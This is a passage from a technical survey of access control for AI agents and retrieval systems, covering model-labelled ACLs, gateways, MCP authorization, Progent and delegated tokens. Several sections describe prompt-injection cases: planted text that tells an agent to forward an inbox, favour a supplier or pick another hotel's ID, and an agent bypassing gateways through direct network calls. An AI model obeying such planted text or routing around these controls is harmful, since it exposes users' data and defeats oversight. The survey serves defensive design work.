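4. the requester has an assignment to the person the document is about, if the tier requires one.

The gate denies access at the first failed check and permits it only if every check passes, so an unknown role or an empty ACL leads to a refusal.

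The gate's decision doesn't depend on how the request is worded. A nurse who writes that she urgently needs a psychiatric record gets the same answer as one who simply asks for it. This matters more when an agent writes the request, because the agent may have read a planted instruction earlier. The gate doesn't read the document's content either, so it can decide before any software fetches the text.

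The test used an invented clinic with 105 synthetic documents of 21 types, including prescriptions, salary letters and insurance claims. The 24 simulated requesters were ten patients, four doctors, four nurses, two billing specialists, two personnel managers and two IT contractors. Pairing every requester with every document gives 2,520 decisions. Under the hand-written labels, the gate permitted 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirms that the program works as designed, but it can't establish whether the policy was a good one.

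### Letting a model write the labels

The researchers then replaced the human labeller with a model and changed nothing else. The model received each document's title, type, subject and full text, along with the clinic's definitions of seven sensitivity tiers and six roles. It chose a tier for each document and listed the roles that should have access. The researchers tested six models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, and had each configuration label the whole collection five times from identical inputs.

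| Configuration | Tier correct | ACL correct | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
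| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

All the columns except the last come from the first run. The gate should deny most of the 2,520 requests in the test, so wrong permissions are better measured as a share of the requests it permitted. With Sonnet 5's labels, the gate permitted 289 requests, and 64 of those (22%) were forbidden. GPT-5.4's labels instead caused the gate to block 39% of legitimate requests. Restoring the correct labels one field at a time showed that errors in the ACL field caused every wrong permission.

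Bigger models weren't reliably better, as the three GPT-5.4 sizes show. A majority vote over the five runs, which the paper reports for only two models, didn't reliably help either. For Opus 4.8, the vote produced 33 wrong permissions, compared with 34 to 57 in single runs. For Sonnet 5, it produced 66, more than any single run.

The variation between runs is harder to dismiss than the errors, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a company labels its documents once, some employees' access will depend on chance variation in that run. The Anthropic models ran at default settings, which may include deliberate randomness, so the table doesn't fairly compare the two providers' consistency. The OpenAI models still varied with that randomness set to zero wherever the interface allowed it.

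A second experiment used 214 disclosures of medical information from real court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. With no gate, each model judged directly whether the law permitted the disclosure, prohibited it or didn't apply. The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts in 87.8% of cases but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety here, because a model that never answered "prohibited" but got every other case right would have scored 90.7%.

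### Whether the access list is in the text

*Privacy Conductor* explains the weak ACL results by arguing that a document's content doesn't determine who should receive it. This is logically correct, since two clinics can hold identical lab reports and have different rules about whether nurses may read them. Similarly, the text of Ana's contract wouldn't show that an administrator had withdrawn her access.

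It is less clear that this explains the numbers in the table. The prompt included instructions to grant the fewest necessary roles, to send clinical records to clinical staff and financial records to billing, and to restrict mental-health records to doctors, so the models didn't have to guess the policy from the documents. GPT-5.4-mini got 80% of the ACLs exactly right, which would be hard to explain if the necessary information had been missing altogether.

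The scoring also exaggerates the gap between tiers and ACLs. A tier is one choice out of seven, and the document's type, which the models could see, determined the tier for 90 of the 105 documents. An ACL counted as correct only if all six roles were right. A model that judged each role correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right only 53% of the time ($0.9^6$).

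GPT-5.4 gave the same ACL in all five runs for 76% of the documents, but matched the clinic's ACL on only 23%. It seems to have applied its own fairly stable rule, which was stricter in effect than the clinic's. A careful person might have read "minimum necessary" the same way. Because a single annotator wrote the official labels, the study can't distinguish a model's mistake from a disagreement that two people would also have had.

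The study also used only synthetic documents from one imaginary clinic, and all the participants acted in good faith. In a real company, whoever writes a document could add a line asking the labelling model to mark it as public. The study is therefore good evidence that model-written ACLs are unstable, but weaker evidence about how often they would be wrong elsewhere.

### Models that judge each request

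Others have let a model judge access at the time of the request, because labels follow the boundaries of files and categories rather than meaning. A role described in ordinary language could cover a new kind of document as soon as it appears, without anyone tagging it.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) builds such a system from small models that a company can run on its own computers. One model call checks the question against a description of the user's role. The system then searches with the role added to the query, a separate program checks that the retrieved text supports the answer, and another model call checks the answer. The test used 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each class of character may use only certain spells. Of the 389 questions, 261 were ones the system should block.

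The best version of ARBITER was right 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of blocked questions that were forbidden) with recall (the share of forbidden questions that were blocked). A static filter that matched the user's class against tags on the documents scored between 0.93 and 0.94. A system that blocked every question would score 0.80, so the difference is larger than it looks. The reported precision and recall imply that, with the same answering model, ARBITER let through about 23 forbidden questions and the static filter about 5. They wrongly blocked similar numbers of the 128 permitted questions, roughly 35 and 32.

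The static filter's errors all arose outside the tag matching. Some occurred because the search discarded relevant documents with a similarity below 0.5, and others because the answering model already knew the game and answered from memory. A model is much less likely to know a company's private contracts, unless the company has trained it on them.

The models in *ARBITER* had to interpret a loosely worded role. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) removed that difficulty by putting the exact policy in the prompt. They took two collections of questions about databases and gave each database four roles, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. The model saw the policy, the database's structure and the question, and had to write a database query or refuse. An ordinary program determined the correct decision by comparing the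 tables and columns needed to answer the question with those the role may see.

On the easier collection, GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.80 for refusals in a single step, and 0.88 when one call wrote the query and a second checked it against the policy. The two-step method still let through about one forbidden question in seven. On the harder collection, its score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. A model trained on examples of correct refusals scored highest on the easier collection (0.93), but only 0.66 on the harder one, which it hadn't been trained on.

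Missing information can't explain these errors, because the models were given everything they needed. Stronger models now exist and would probably make fewer mistakes. But when a policy is this exact, the program that marked the answers could also have enforced it without these errors. Klisura and colleagues point out that real rules are often incomplete or overlapping, and that people inherit rights through hierarchies or receive them temporarily. A model's judgement might help more in such cases, but their test didn't include any.

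### Putting permissions inside the model

A filter on retrieved documents doesn't stop a model from revealing what it learned in training. If a company trains one model on every department's files, any employee who can use the model may be able to extract any department's information. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) make the model's answers follow the organisation's access rules. They group records that require the same credentials into a domain and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each domain. The software can then use only the adapters that match the requester's credentials. They also define when a response is relevant to a domain, so that evaluators can test whether the separation worked.

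Adapters suit a company with a few large, stable domains, but they suit Ana's contract badly because there is no adapter to remove when one person loses access to one document. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects more generally to dividing a model's parameters by privilege, arguing that knowledge belonging to one privilege level is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from the model's general abilities.

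*PERMIT*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), leaves the original model unchanged and intervenes while it writes. (It is unrelated to the paper on agents' memory with almost the same name.) At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state. Sun and colleagues found that stating a user's permissions in the prompt shifts this list in a fairly regular way. In one model with 3,584 numbers per hidden state, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in the shifts. *PERMIT* learns a small set of such directions, $R$, and replaces the hidden state $h$ with

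$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\mathsf{T}}(\tilde z - z), \qquad z = Rh$$

Here $z$ is the part of the hidden state along those directions, $\tilde z$ is the same part after an adjustment learned for the user's permission level, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The method worked best with $\alpha$ around 0.5. At higher values, the model also began to suppress information the user was allowed to have.

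The test used medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents, with four permission levels for each role, and put restricted information in the models' context. Without access controls, two small models revealed some of it in about 97% of answers. Stating the access rules in the prompt cut this to 9.0% for the first model and 42.2% for the second, while the better version of *PERMIT* cut it to 0.0% and 2.5%. When users tried tricks such as claiming to be an administrator, the first model leaked restricted information in 14.0% of answers with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with *PERMIT*.

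The method clearly improves on instructing a model to withhold restricted content, and it can allow one part of a record while withholding another, which a document filter can't. But the restricted items in the test were defined data fields, and in many systems ordinary software could remove those before calling the model. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, a trained adjustment for each permission level, and the user's correct permission level from another source. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say the method strengthens existing access control rather than replacing it.

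### Wrong labels and missing names

Exact filters are vulnerable when some labels are wrong, as Liu and colleagues noted of the defences for graph retrieval. The share of forbidden documents that get through depends on the kind of error. Suppose that Ana may read 500 of 10,000 documents, and that labelling errors make the filter decide wrongly on a random 5% of them. She keeps access to 475 of her own documents and gains access to 475 forbidden ones, so half of what she can read is forbidden. If each wrong label instead names one of 19 other departments at random, only about 25 forbidden documents are labelled as her department's, or 5% of what she can read.

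Real permission errors are seldom random. A connector that mishandles an inherited permission sets the wrong access for every file in the folder, usually in the same direction, and the folder may well be one that someone took special care to restrict.

Filters that judge meaning have trouble when the obvious clues are missing. Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, trained a small model to spot car engineers' confidential questions before the software sent them to an outside company's model. This filter protects questions rather than documents, but it must also judge sensitivity from wording. It caught 100 of 101 confidential questions that named a project, but recall dropped to 74.35% when the test also included confidential questions without project names.

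Liu and colleagues cite that number for questions that omit names, but it also covers questions that include them. The published scores imply that the filter caught only 42 of the 90 questions without names, or 47%. On the full set, a human expert's recall was 76.44%, little better than the filter's, so the model isn't the only reason questions were missed. A question about moving a door bracket can reveal a design weakness to someone who knows the car but look harmless to anyone else.

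### Drafting labels and approving access

*Privacy Conductor* recommends that a model draft the descriptive labels, an accountable person approve the ACL, and the gate enforce the approved version. The study did not test this arrangement, but it fits the results better than full automation does. Models were fairly good at identifying a document's type, and the decisions they made badly were ones that a clinic or company is accountable for anyway.

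The clinic's 105 documents used only nine different sets of permitted roles, so a records manager could approve a rule for each type of document and deal with exceptions separately, instead of approving documents one at a time. The same could work for a million documents if they fall into a manageable number of types.

Deriving the ACL automatically from the tier a model assigns would be a mistake. The models got 14% to 22% of the tiers wrong, mostly on records that mixed clinical and financial material. Those errors did little harm in the experiment because the gate used the tier only to decide whether a requester needed an assignment. If the tier also determined which roles had access, billing staff could read a patient record mislabelled as financial. A person should therefore review mixed records before they enter the index.

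A model's descriptions can also help find mistakes in permissions that people set. If the model describes a spreadsheet as salary data and the source system shares it with the whole company, the software can withhold the spreadsheet and flag it for its owner to check. A false alarm takes the owner a few minutes to resolve, and the model can't give anyone access.

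## Enforcing policy at the API layer

An approved access list protects a document only if every program that reads the document checks the list. Ana's assistant might reach the same contract through the company index, a file-sharing tool or an old email attachment, and a different developer may have written the code for each route. A filter on the index covers only the first route, and no document filter covers actions such as sending an email.

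With API-layer enforcement, every retrieval, model call and tool call has to go through a server's application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the server accepts from other programs. The server checks each call against the company's policy.

### One request from start to finish

When Ana asks her assistant to compare the two suppliers and reply to one of them, the request goes through these steps:

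1. Authentication: the server verifies the signature and expiry date of the token that came with the request, and learns from it that Ana is a buyer in the purchasing department.
2. Check on the route: a route is the address for one kind of request, such as starting an agent run or deleting an index. The server checks that buyers may start agent runs.
3. Check on the resource: the request names a particular index and a particular model, and the server checks that Ana may use both.
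4. Filtered read: the search returns only chunks that Ana may read. The severance letter stays out, and so does the contract if its label is up to date.
5. Context assembly: the server joins the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the permitted chunks.
6. Model call: the server sends this context to the model.
7. Proposed tool call: the model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, for instance "send email" with an address and a message. No email has left yet.
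8. Second check: the server compares the tool, its arguments and Ana's identity with the policy.
9. Result: if the policy permits the call, the server runs the tool and adds the output to the context. Otherwise it adds an error message, and the model can try something else or tell Ana what it couldn't do.

The run then returns to context assembly, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. Many agents call the model before retrieving anything and let it choose the search terms. In these agents, the search is also a proposed tool call, so the server checks it before the database runs it.

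The error message needs careful wording because the model may repeat it to the user. For example, "Access denied to the Keller acquisition file" would tell Ana that the file exists.

### OGX and its three checks

Arceo and Narsing built their system on OGX, an open-source server formerly called Llama Stack. It accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's Responses API, where a single request can trigger several model and tool calls before the server returns an answer. Developers can therefore connect existing agent software to OGX without rewriting it.

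OGX checks authorization when a request arrives at a route, and again when it looks up which database or model the request names. It checks a third time in storage, where it builds the database query from the requester's attributes so that only matching rows come back. The default policy gives access only to a resource's owner and to anyone whose roles, teams or projects match those attached to the resource. Because the checks overlap, if a developer adds a route and forgets to protect it, the checks on the database and its rows should still apply.

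The design assumes three kinds of adversary. A malicious tenant may write queries, including prompt injections, to obtain another tenant's data. A compromised client may call unprotected addresses or tamper with tool calls. A faulty tool may pass one tenant's data to another. Arceo and Narsing exclude attackers who control the server itself and insiders with access to the infrastructure. This is a large exclusion because the design puts every check on the server.

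Their list also leaves out an outsider who plants instructions in a document that the requester is allowed to read, like the supplier's offer in Ana's case. They claim guarantees about who receives data, but whether planted text can make an agent misuse its tools depends on how strict the rules for tool calls are.

Because the server assumes that the model may leak anything it receives, it has to treat a chunk as disclosed to Ana as soon as the chunk enters her context, even if the answer never mentions it. If the server refuses a request, it should do so before calling the model. Tenants can share model deployments because the server controls what each call contains. For example, twenty departments that use three models can share three deployments instead of running sixty.

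### Why the loop runs on the server

Many agent frameworks run the loop in the client, which might be a program on Ana's laptop or an application that her department operates. The client requests chunks from the search service, sends them to the model, reads the proposed tool call and runs the tool. If the client has a bug or an attacker controls it, it can:

- call a search that has no filter;
- run a tool without asking whether the policy permits it;
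- change a tool's output before the model receives it;
- carry chunks from one user's session into another's;
- leave any of this out of the logs.

In Arceo and Narsing's experiments, a client-side loop that used the filtered search leaked nothing, but they note that this depends on the client choosing the filtered search. They conclude that the loop should run on the server, where the client controls what to ask but not how retrieval happens.

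This argument is weaker for retrieval than for tools. If every endpoint of the search service requires Ana's own token and filters results by it, a hostile client can obtain only what Ana may already read. The danger comes from an unfiltered endpoint, or from a client that holds a shared password for the whole index, and a company could remove both without moving the agent loop. With tools, a client that holds the mail system's password can send any email, and no rule on the agent server will stop it.

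Some tools, such as one that edits a file on Ana's laptop, have to run on the client. OGX can mark these tools as client-side but can't enforce rules on them.

The server-side loop was also slower. With filtering on, the average request took 6.9 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for the client-side loop. Arceo and Narsing attribute the difference to the extra round trip for running tools. With 25 requests at once, the server-side loop completed 2.6 per second and the client-side loop 4.2. Arceo and Narsing recommend the client-side loop when all the tenants are trusted and the work needs quick answers, and they expect most companies to end up using both.

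### Gateways and policy engines

A company that can't replace its agent software can put a gateway in front of the services the software uses. A gateway receives each request on its way to another service and forwards only the ones the policy permits. What it can enforce depends on what information reaches it:

| Where the check happens | Information available | Information usually missing |
|---|---|---|
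| Server that runs the loop | Requester, chunks with their labels, model calls, server-side tool calls | What client-side tools do |
| Gateway in front of the model | All text sent to the model and returned by it, including proposed tool calls | Labels on the chunks, whether a tool ran |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Caller's identity, tool name, arguments, output | The conversation that led to the call |
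| Policy engine | The attributes that the enforcement point sends | Everything else |

A gateway in front of the model can limit spending, block certain models and search the text for data such as card numbers. But a retrieved chunk has usually lost its access label by the time it reaches the gateway in a long prompt, so the gateway can't detect that a paragraph came from a contract the user is no longer allowed to read.

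Such a gateway must also be trustworthy itself. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) explains that the encryption between the application and an outside gateway usually ends at the gateway. Its operator can therefore read the prompts, responses and credentials, and also writes the logs that customers would need to check the operator's conduct. The paper cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers (services that pass requests on to models) that found cases of malicious code inserted into returned tool calls, so an agent might run a tool call that the model never proposed.

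A gateway in front of the tools is better placed to control actions because it receives the tool's name and arguments in separate fields. It can also hide tools. For example, when an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway from the open-source project Kuadrant can return only those the user may call. This makes the model less likely to pick a forbidden tool, but the gateway must still check each call because a model can name a tool that wasn't on its list.

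A policy engine is a ready-made policy decision point that any server or gateway can consult. Two well-known engines are Cedar, which AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent, which Kuadrant's gateway supports.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many tool gateways handle requests in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client calls them on the agent's behalf. The current authorization rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026.

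A client that sends a request without a token receives a 401 refusal that gives the location of the authorization server, which issues tokens. The refusal should also name the scopes the client needs, which are short labels for kinds of access, such as "files:read". The client then opens a browser window where the user signs in and approves the access. After approval, the client receives a token and must attach it to every later request.

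If the agent later tries to write a file with a token that covers only reading, the server should return a 403 error and name the missing scope. The client can then request a token that covers both the old scopes and the missing one, a procedure called step-up authorization. Under the specification, clients should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

An MCP server must also check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for that MCP server. Otherwise, a dishonest weather service could take the token it received from Ana's assistant and use it to open her files on another server. For the same reason, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. To call that service, the server must obtain a separate token.

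The protocol leaves two large gaps. First, authorization is optional and is specified only for servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment instead. Second, the specification doesn't define what a scope covers. The "files:read" scope permits reading files, but the server must determine which files Ana may read, so it still needs a document filter.

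The July revision of MCP requires a server that supports authorization to validate the caller's token, so Arceo and Narsing overstate the gap when they write that MCP establishes what an agent can do but doesn't specify who may do it. They are right that the protocol doesn't separate one tenant's documents from another's.

### A policy written out

A policy for Ana's assistant could start with four rules:

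```
deny everything by default

permit search(index)
  when requester.department = "purchasing"
   and index = "purchasing"

permit send_email(to, body, attachments)
  when requester.department = "purchasing"
   and to is in approved_suppliers

forbid send_email(to, body, attachments)
  when attachments is not empty
```

If a "permit" and a "forbid" both match, the "forbid" overrides the "permit". The assistant can send a plain reply to an approved supplier. If it attaches a contract, the last rule blocks the email. If it writes to an unknown address or searches the personnel index, no "permit" matches, so the default applies.

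Cedar resolves conflicts the same way, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, apparently a copy of an AWS article. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the language has no loops, which keeps decisions fast.

An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits refunds only if the user is John and the amount is under $500. The rule applies to each call separately, so an agent working for John could issue ten refunds of $499, or nearly $5,000, unless the gateway also supplies a running total and the rule limits it.

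### Progent: rules for a single task

A company-wide policy has to permit everything that any legitimate task might need, which is far more than a particular task needs. For example, Ana's assistant rarely has to send an email when she only asks for a summary. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) addresses this by having a language model write a separate policy for each task, and ordinary software then enforces that policy.

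Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. A condition can require an exact value, a number below some limit, or text that fits a pattern. Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent receives an explanation of the refusal and can continue with the rest of the task.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes new rules that allow reading mail, looking up the account and posting messages. Once the agent finds the account name, the model tightens the posting rule to allow messages only to that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction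 to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, but no rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

The planted instruction might also fool the policy-writing model into proposing a rule that allows the email. Progent therefore compares every new policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

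A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If one exists, the update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Otherwise, the update can take effect automatically because it gives the agent no new permissions.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

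Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion, modeling the worst case of a user who clicks "yes" to everything, so these headline results don't test the solver's guarantee. The low attack success rates therefore show that the model mostly wrote sensible rules. Even when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, the rate on AgentDojo was only 2.5%, probably because the model wrote that policy from the user's request before reading anything an attacker could have planted. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions, but a busy user may still approve requests without reading them.

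*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent still depends on a model to disregard malicious instructions. The second objection applies fully when the system approves all expansions automatically, but it is weaker when a person reviews them, because a fooled model can then only request more access.

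### What the large platforms offer

As of late 2026, at least two large cloud companies offer this kind of enforcement for agents. The descriptions below come from the vendors, not from independent tests.

AWS made its version generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An administrator writes Cedar rules and attaches them to a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits. On its security blog, AWS calls this a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but specifies that it applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway.

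Google's Agent Gateway covers requests from outside clients to agents and from agents to tools anywhere, according to Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Each agent has its own identity, which Identity-Aware Proxy checks against the company's access rules. The gateway also decodes MCP tool calls, so a rule can test, for example, whether a tool is marked as read-only. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* lists the proxy for agents as a preview, which usually means customers can try a feature before the vendor fully supports it.

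Anthropic controls access at the level of connectors, its name for the MCP servers that users can add to its Claude assistant. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an administrator can authorize a connector once for the whole organisation, and employees then get access through their existing groups. Arceo and Narsing consider Databricks' agent framework the closest commercial parallel to OGX. The framework applies Databricks' data catalogue and its access rules to agents, but they note that it ties customers to Databricks' other products.

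Developers who build agents with a general-purpose framework usually have to add these checks themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found no built-in authorization in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and partial coverage in MCP. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, so they have a commercial interest in this result. They ran only LangGraph and judged the others by reading code or the specification. Still, anyone can check whether a framework includes an authorization feature. Dantuluri and Sundi also acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

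They also built a small authorization broker, which blocked all four attack types they tried. They haven't released it, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but this is weak evidence because any system that verifies signatures correctly should reject random forgeries.

### Where the approach breaks

A gateway can only control requests that go through it. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that tools built into the agent then bypass it. An agent that can run commands may also bypass the official email tool by writing a short program that contacts the mail server directly. To prevent this, a company has to block the agent's other network connections and keep the tools' passwords where only the gateway can use them.

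Exact rules can't check what a message means. Suppose the line in the supplier's offer is a request for Ana's assistant to mention the other supplier's prices in its reply. The policy above permits that reply because the recipient is an approved supplier and the email has no attachment. Shi and colleagues exclude a related attack from their claims, in which an attacker uses planted text to persuade an agent to favour one product among several valid choices. The task needs every tool call made in such an attack.

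Vendors have begun to add checks that read the text. Google Cloud lets administrators write "semantic governance" policies in ordinary language, which are meant to keep tool calls in line with the user's intent. AWS customers can make a Cedar rule depend on scores between 0 and 1 from a content checker, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* demonstrates. The rule compares the score with a threshold exactly, but the score is still a judgement about language, subject to the kinds of errors that models made when they judged access directly. Such checks are safer as an extra reason to refuse a call than as a reason to permit one. Another approach restricts calls according to where their data came from.

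The checks take little time. In OGX, they added about 19 milliseconds to a search: 14 for a trip to the login service, 5 to find the right store and less than 1 to evaluate the policy. Dantuluri and Sundi report 2.6 microseconds per decision for their broker, but they measured it on one laptop, without the network trip that accounts for most of the delay in OGX. Arceo and Narsing also state that filtering doesn't reduce the number of requests a system can handle, but their results are mixed. At 25 simultaneous requests, the client-side loop fell from 5.4 to 4.2 requests per second with the filter on, while the server-side loop rose from 2.2 to 2.6. Variation in the outside model service may explain both changes.

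Putting every check in one place also creates a single point of failure. If the policy service stops and the gateway fails closed, every agent in the company stops too. If the gateway lets requests through, an attacker can bypass the rules by overloading the policy service. If the login service, the policy service and the gateway each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work at once about 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 26 hours of interruption a year. Running several copies of each service reduces this. Caching recent decisions also helps during an outage, although cached decisions go out of date just as cached permissions do.

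Finally, the gateway enforces mistaken rules too. Under a default of denial, a missing "permit" makes somebody's task fail and that person complains, but nobody has a reason to complain about a "permit" that is too broad. For example, a developer might allow email to any address that ends in "keller.com", which also allows "notkeller.com", a domain that an attacker can register. Progent's solver wouldn't detect this mistake in an initial policy because it only compares new policies with old ones.

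Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* recommends first setting up the gateway in dry-run mode. Dry-run modes record the requests that would have been blocked but let them through. An administrator can use the record to find missing permissions before they interrupt anyone's work. The record is much less helpful for finding rules that are too broad, because wrongly permitted requests look the same in it as legitimate ones. To find those rules, someone has to write test requests that the policy should refuse, such as an email to "notkeller.com", and rerun them after every rule change.

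## Whose authority a retrieval request carries

A gateway and the document store behind it can apply Ana's permissions only if the request identifies her. If her assistant logs in to the store with its own account, the store applies that account's permissions instead of hers.

### The agent's account or the user's

Developers often give an agent one account that can read everything any of the agent's users might need, because this is quick to set up. An assistant for buyers in five countries could read all five countries' contracts. The store returns any contract the assistant requests, and only the developer's code filters out those a particular buyer isn't allowed to see. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, because it could write to files that its users couldn't. A broad account is still reasonable for work that no particular person requested, such as the nightly job that copies documents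 into the index.

Some users instead give the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as already common. The agent then can't exceed its user's permissions, but the mail system's log can't show whether Ana or her assistant sent an email. Ana also can't cut off the assistant without changing her password. The post also warns about API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Anyone who obtains a copy of a key can use it, and copies often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

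Delegation avoids both problems. The agent has its own identity and receives a temporary credential that specifies which user it is working for. The log can then record that the agent read a contract on Ana's behalf, and an administrator can block the agent without locking Ana out.

### How a delegated token reaches the data store

When Ana asks her assistant to find a contract, delegation works like this:

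1. Ana signs in, and the company's login service gives her session a token. The token lists her name and groups, and the service signs it with a private key that nobody else holds.
2. The assistant's software proves its own identity to the login service, presents Ana's token and asks for another one to use at the document store. This step is called token exchange.
3. The login service checks that this assistant may act for Ana and issues the new token.
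4. The software attaches the new token to the search request. The model never needs to see it.
5. The store verifies the signature with the login service's public key. It also checks that the token is meant for this store and hasn't expired. If any check fails, the store refuses the request.
6. The store takes Ana's groups from the token, turns them into a filter and runs the search.

In simplified form, the new token might contain:

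```
user:       ana
agent:      purchasing-assistant
valid at:   document-store
allows:     read
groups:     purchasing-europe
expires:    10:05
```

If someone changes "purchasing-europe" to "personnel", the signature no longer matches and the store rejects the token. The token's five-minute lifetime limits the damage from theft and outdated permissions. If the login service issues the token at 10:00 and Ana leaves the group at 10:01, the assistant can use her old access for another four minutes.

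A thief can still use an ordinary token until it expires. To prevent this, the login service can bind the token to a key held by the assistant's software, which must then prove with each request that it has the key. Security then depends on protecting the key. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed in a test of their broker that a stolen token still works for an attacker who can also present the agent's identity.

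An agent that hands part of its work to another agent can request a narrower token for that part. Dantuluri and Sundi compared this with passing on a broad credential in a simulation with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who took over the second agent could perform all 8,100 actions with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the narrowed token. The 1.5 reflects the size of the tasks they generated, so it doesn't predict the figure for a real company. More generally, adding documents and tools to the system doesn't increase what a narrowed token can reach.

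### When the model names the customer

A delegated token limits what the agent can read, but many tools let the model choose what to read within that limit. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in hotel-management software run by the company where three of the four authors work. One tool in the experiment took the form `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. The model fills in the hotel's identifier, and the server checks that the user may see that hotel before returning its reservations.

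In ordinary software, it is enough to check that the user may see the requested hotel's data, because the program's code determines which hotel it requests. An attacker who wants another hotel's data has to change the code or steal a credential. In an agent, the model picks the hotel identifier after reading its context, which may include a guest's note or a supplier's email. An attacker can plant text there that changes which identifier the model picks, and the check still passes if the user may see both hotels.

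Let $E(p)$ be the set of hotels that requester $p$ may see. An attacker who controls what the model asks for can reach

$$\text{Reachable}(p)=\bigcup_{t\in E(p)}\text{Rows}(t)$$

The agent can reach every row for every hotel its user may see, regardless of what the task needs. Suppose that Omar, an invented regional manager, may see 40 hotels with 5,000 reservations each, and asks his agent to summarise next week's arrivals at one of them. The task needs at most 5,000 reservations, but the agent can reach 40 × 5,000 = 200,000, so at least 97.5% of them are irrelevant to the task. If a receptionist who may see only that hotel made the same request, the agent could reach only its 5,000 reservations.

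Baig and colleagues call such a model a stochastic deputy. It has more authority than the request needs, may choose differently given identical inputs, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. They argue that telling the model to stay with one hotel can't guarantee that it will, because the instruction is more text competing with the attacker's. Testing can't guarantee this either, since a run of successful trials only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate.

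### Taking the choice away from the model

The proposed remedy makes three changes:

- The tool becomes `get_reservations(limit)`, so the model has no field in which to name a hotel.
- The server takes the permitted hotels from the signed token and ignores any identity that the client writes elsewhere in the request.
- Software below the tool adds the hotel condition to every query, so the tool's developer can't forget it.

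The last change matters because developers can easily forget a condition. With 30 tools and 20 tables, there are up to 600 places to leave one out. The database can add the condition itself, through row-level security or an equivalent, or all queries can go through one module that adds it. The module is weaker because any program with its own database connection can bypass it and read every hotel's data. The production system that Baig and colleagues measured uses such a module.

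The condition must also cover every table a query combines. In their database, a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. For the worst pair of tables, this happened in 15.72% of rows. A filter on bookings alone would have returned names and telephone numbers from other hotels.

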